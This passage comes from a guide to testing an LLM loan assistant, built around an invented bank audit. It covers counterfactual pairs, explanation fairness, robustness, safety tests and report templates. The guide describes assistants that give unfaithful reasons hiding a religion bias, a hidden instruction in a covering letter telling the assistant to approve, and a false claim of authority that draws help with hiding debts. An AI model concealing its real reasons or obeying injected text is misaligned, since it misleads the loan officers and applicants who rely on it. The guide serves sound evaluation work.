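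The bank can rerun each flipped pair ten times to separate real flips from chance ones. It can choose borderline applications, where a small influence is more likely to change the outcome, although the flip rate will then overstate the rate among all applicants. It can also change something that ought to matter, such as lowering the debt ratio from 41% to 35%, and check that the assistant's stated reasons change to match. But an assistant that reports debts accurately may still omit religion from its reasons.

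The bank could also plant an influence in a test copy of its assistant. This would show whether its test can detect a hidden influence, but not how often the real assistant hides one. Arcuschin and colleagues tested their method this way by instructing Gemma 3 27B to favor or disfavor certain attributes, and either to hide this in its reasoning or to state it openly. The method caught 34 of the 40 hidden biases and flagged none of the 40 open ones.

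### Do all applicants get equally good explanations?

Even if an assistant's decisions are fair, it may explain them better to some people than to others. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens tested this in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), using conventional models that made decisions about credit, employment and education. They took 100 unfavorable decisions from each of four datasets, calculated how much each factor had contributed, and had five language models explain the results. They could then check the explanations against the calculated contributions.

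On a dataset of Saudi employees, GPT-4o mini correctly described whether the most important factor had helped or hurt for 70% of men but only 37% of women. It treated one to five years of work experience as a disadvantage when the underlying model had counted it as an advantage, and women were twice as likely as men to have that much experience. Hiding protected attributes from the language models did not remove such errors. More accurate models avoided them, and the researchers found no such gaps for Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1.

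Other gaps appeared only when the language model was given the protected attribute. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained law school rejections, 38% of its explanations for non-white applicants included a statement that protected attributes had played no role, compared with 12% for white applicants. These statements took up part of the 250-word limit. Explanations for non-white applicants covered 14.7% of the less important factors when the model was given their race, and 28.0% when it was not.

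If a bank tells its assistant to mention protected characteristics to raise its disclosure rate, the assistant could give more disclaimers and less explanation. Van den Bulck and colleagues recommend auditing the fairness of explanations separately from the fairness of decisions. The bank can't check the loan assistant's reasons against how much each factor contributed to a decision, because those contributions aren't known. But it can compare the reasons given for the two versions of each application by their length, tone and number of specific factors.

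### Adding robustness and safety

To test robustness, the bank rewords each gardening club version without changing its facts. Suppose 380 of the 400 reworded applications get the same recommendation, and the main reason changes in 57 of those, or 15%. In the unchanged reruns, 392 applications kept their recommendation, and the main reason changed in 39 of those, or 10%. Rewording therefore seems to make the main reason change about 5 percentage points more often, with a margin of error almost as large. This test doesn't show whether the reasons are correct.

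The bank has now run the 400 applications four times (gardening club, mosque, unchanged rerun and rewording), for a total of 1,600 runs. Three separate tests, each with its own baseline, would need 2,400.

Rewording a letter may also affect fairness. Arcuschin and colleagues found that two Gemma 3 models approved loan applications with a formal tone 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often, usually without citing the tone. If the bank's rewording makes a letter more formal, a changed decision may show that the assistant penalizes people who write informally. The bank should keep the tone constant in its robustness test and vary it on purpose in its fairness test.

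Safety tests need their own prompts, because ordinary loan applications rarely produce harmful output. Suppose the bank sends 100 requests for help hiding debts from a lender, and the assistant helps with five. In three of those, the user claimed to be the branch manager and said the matter was urgent. The tester removes the claim to be the manager and reruns the otherwise unchanged prompts several times. If the assistant now refuses, the claim was part of the cause, and the tester can check whether the reasoning trace or the stated reason mentions it. Because there are only three cases, the report should describe each one.

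Testers can check refusals in a similar way. If the assistant declines a request and cites "the bank's data protection policy", the tester can remove that policy from a test copy of its instructions and ask again. If the assistant still refuses, the policy was not necessary for the refusal, and the stated reason is at best incomplete. IMDA recommends a similar comparison, running a system with and without its instructions, to find out whether the instructions work.

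An applicant could also hide an instruction in a covering letter telling the assistant to recommend approval. A security test counts how often this succeeds. Testers can then read the reasons the assistant gives in those cases to check whether a loan officer would get any warning, or would see only "stable income and manageable debts".

### When passing one test means failing another

IMDA's data leakage tests treat a system's instructions, internal guidelines and filtering rules as sensitive. Suppose the assistant tells an applicant, "The bank's instructions are to refer applicants whose debt payments exceed 40% of income." This reason may be accurate, but software that searches for text from the instructions will count it as a leak. If the bank then forbids the assistant to discuss its instructions, applicants may get reasons like "does not meet our criteria", which pass the leakage test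 but don't explain the decision.

The bank should settle this before testing by listing what the assistant may reveal and to whom. IMDA says that what counts as sensitive depends on the audience and the system's purpose. It also advises including some legitimate requests in leakage tests to catch excessive refusals. The bank can treat questions about the reasons for a decision as legitimate. The assistant could then disclose the 40% limit, but not passwords, security filters or other customers' data. A bank that wants to keep its lending criteria secret should first check applicants' legal right to be given reasons.

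Filters cause a less obvious conflict. A filter that deletes religious references from the assistant's replies might improve the assistant's score for undesirable content, but it would also cut the disclosure rate in the example from 15% to zero without removing any of the 40 flips. The tester should therefore record each reason before and after filtering.

A filter that removes the line about the mosque before the model reads it is more useful, because it should prevent most of those flips. But the applicant's name or school may still suggest her religion, so the bank would need to test those cues instead.

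IMDA also suggests telling the model to disregard certain attributes. This may reduce bias, but it may also lead the assistant to write that it disregarded religion, whether or not it did. After any such change, the bank should measure the flips and the disclosure rate again.

### Building the test in Inspect or Moonshot

Evaluation frameworks handle the repetitive parts of this work. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, the dataset, solver and scorer for the loan assistant could work as follows:

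- Each item in the dataset holds the versions of one application, with the changed attribute stored as metadata.
- A custom solver sends each version in a separate conversation, so that one answer can't influence another. It can also rerun a pair automatically if the recommendations differ.
- A custom scorer extracts "approve" or "refer" from each answer, compares them, and saves the reasons from flipped pairs for review.

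Two of Inspect's default settings could distort the results. Its standard accuracy measure averages over every item, so it would report 6 disclosures among 400 pairs as 1.5%. The tester needs a custom measure that divides by the 40 flipped pairs. When a language model grades the answers, Inspect uses the model under test by default, so the loan assistant's model would grade its own explanations unless the tester names another.

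The bank should connect the framework to the whole assistant, including its instructions, document search and filters. The assistant should give its recommendation and reason in the same order as in daily use. Many ready-made tests use multiple-choice questions that the assistant answers without explanation, so they cannot test explainability alongside fairness, robustness or safety.

Moonshot, from the AI Verify Foundation, has similar parts under different names. A "connector" links it to the system under test, a "recipe" combines datasets, prompt templates and metrics, and a "cookbook" is a collection of recipes. The foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* lists cookbooks for hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and adversarial prompts, but none for bias in decisions. The bank could use these cookbooks, which include 25 prompts on financial advice, for part of its safety testing,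 but it would have to build the perturbation test itself. Moonshot's datasets pair each prompt with a correct response, but a perturbation test compares two answers with each other, so it would need a custom metric or a separate comparison afterwards.

Other software can help write the pairs. *LangFair* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) describes a package that finds words related to gender or race in a user's prompts and swaps them. Users can supply word lists for other attributes, such as religion. The package then compares the outputs by sentiment, similarity or classification. It does not measure whether an explanation mentions the swapped attribute, so the bank would have to add that step.

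If the bank has the model's weights, it can test the model's internal workings in the same framework. The UK AI Security Institute's *Model Providers* lists TransformerLens and nnterp, two libraries for examining open models, among the ways to run a model in Inspect. *vLLM-Lens*, a tool for running probes and similar methods quickly, also connects to Inspect. A tester could then record a probe's score for religion alongside each recommendation.

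### What people still have to do

Somebody must check the altered applications. If software replaces the mosque with a gardening club and also drops a sentence about steady employment, either change could explain a different decision. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model screen their alterations for such problems, and it rejected 42% of the candidate attributes. They acknowledge that some flawed alterations may still have passed.

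People should also read the reasons from the flipped pairs. The language model that Arcuschin and colleagues used to detect mentions agreed with human readers 84% of the time, and it erred more often by finding mentions where people found none. At that rate, it would make six or seven mistakes in 40 reasons, about as many as there are mentions in the example. Two people can read 40 short reasons in about an hour, so the bank would gain little from automating this step. For the other 360 pairs, the bank could use a language model and check a sample by hand.

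Finding out whether the explanations help loan officers still takes a separate study with real officers.

### Why explainability doesn't belong in an average

Suppose a vendor turns the example into four scores: 0.90 for fairness (pairs that didn't flip), 0.95 for robustness, 0.95 for safety and 0.15 for disclosure, which is the explainability test. The average "trust score" is 0.74. If the vendor drops the explainability test, the average rises to 0.93.

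The vendor could also reach about 0.94 by raising disclosure to 0.95 and changing nothing else. The assistant would then disclose that it had marked applicants down for mentioning a mosque, but it would still mark down just as many. Disclosure makes discrimination easier to find and challenge, but it doesn't make up for it.

The scores also rest on different amounts of evidence. Three of them come from 100 to 400 cases, while the disclosure score comes from 40 and could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.29. An average doesn't show this difference or which applicants the failures affect. IMDA warns that a system with 99% accuracy may still be unacceptable if the remaining 1% of its answers are dangerous.

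### Setting thresholds without correct explanations

IMDA advises organizations to set thresholds before testing, so that nobody can change them after seeing the results without justifying and documenting the change. The bank usually has no correct explanation to compare the model's with, but it can still set thresholds in several ways.

Rerunning the model on an unchanged application shows how often its decision flips by chance. The bank could require that changing the applicant's religion not cause clearly more flips in one direction than chance would, a test the example fails.

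For disclosure, the bank should apply its limit to the lower end of the interval rather than the measured rate. A result of 32 of 40 is not enough to be reasonably sure that the assistant discloses at least 80% of influences like this one. The bank would need at least 37 of 40, which gives an interval of about 80% to 97%. With only 10 flipped pairs, even a perfect result would fall short, because the interval would start at about 72%.

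Some failures should trigger an investigation no matter how rare they are. IMDA calls a limit of this kind a "hard-gate" and uses it for severe harms. A bank could set one for any model explanation that rules out the influence of a protected characteristic when repeated runs confirm that influence.

The bank can also compare the assistant with its previous version, or with another model given the same applications. IMDA also suggests comparing it with human performance. This works for accuracy but not for faithfulness, because testers can't rerun a loan officer's decision.

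A threshold taken from another kind of test may be too lenient. IMDA describes a test of Mind Interview, a Taiwanese hiring tool, in which testers varied candidates' gender and race but kept their interview answers the same. They applied a US employment guideline that calls for investigation if one group's success rate is less than four-fifths of another's. Suppose the loan assistant approves 220 of the gardening club versions and 188 of the mosque versions, or 85% as many. It meets the four-fifths guideline, yet 36 applications lost their approval when the line about volunteering mentioned a mosque, and nothing else in them had changed.

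### What the report must state

A reader should be able to repeat the test from the report, so the report must identify the exact system, the change made to the applications, the number of runs and the rule for counting a mention. It should also give the numerator, denominator and interval for every rate, the thresholds and any later changes to them, and a list of what was not tested.

One round of testing can miss real effects. When Arcuschin and colleagues repeated their loan test five times on one model, they found a gender bias every time but a bias towards fluent English only four times. The report should therefore state how many rounds the bank ran, including any whose results it did not use.

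This template is filled in for the invented example:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Loan assistant with the model version and instructions in use on 1 December 2026, both kept available for retesting |
| Readers of the explanation | Loan officers and refused applicants |
| Access | Inputs, recommendations and written reasons, before and after filtering; no reasoning traces or weights |
| Cases | 400 past applications, drawn at random by the auditor |
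| Change tested | Volunteering at a mosque instead of a gardening club |
| Runs | One round of 1,600 runs: two versions, an unchanged rerun and a rewording of each application |
| Fairness | 40 of 400 recommendations flipped (10%, interval 7% to 13%); 36 flips went against the mosque version and 4 in its favor |
| Noise | 8 of 400 recommendations flipped on an unchanged rerun |
| Explainability | 6 of 40 reasons mentioned the mosque (15%, interval 7% to 29%); 2 of the 6 stated that it played no part |
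| Robustness | 380 of 400 recommendations stayed the same after rewording; the main reason changed in 57 of the 380, compared with 39 of 392 on unchanged reruns |
| Safety | Harmful help in 5 of 100 prompts; in 3 of the 5, removing a false claim of authority led to a refusal, and 1 of those 3 original answers had mentioned the claim; too few cases for a rate |
| Permitted disclosures | The 40% debt limit and the applicant's own data; not security filters or other customers' data |
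| Scoring | Software compared the recommendations; two people read all 40 reasons from flipped pairs and agreed on 39 |
| Thresholds set before testing | No clear excess of flips against either version; lower end of the disclosure interval at least 80%; investigation of any false denial |
| Result | Failed on fairness and explainability; the two denials need repeated runs to confirm that the mosque mattered |
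| Changes to thresholds | None |
| Not tested | Other religions, names and schools as cues, combinations of attributes, influences nobody suspected, whether the reasons help loan officers |
| Next step | No use on live applications until the bank has corrected the effect of religion and repeated all the tests |
| Retest when | The model, instructions, filters or lending policy change |
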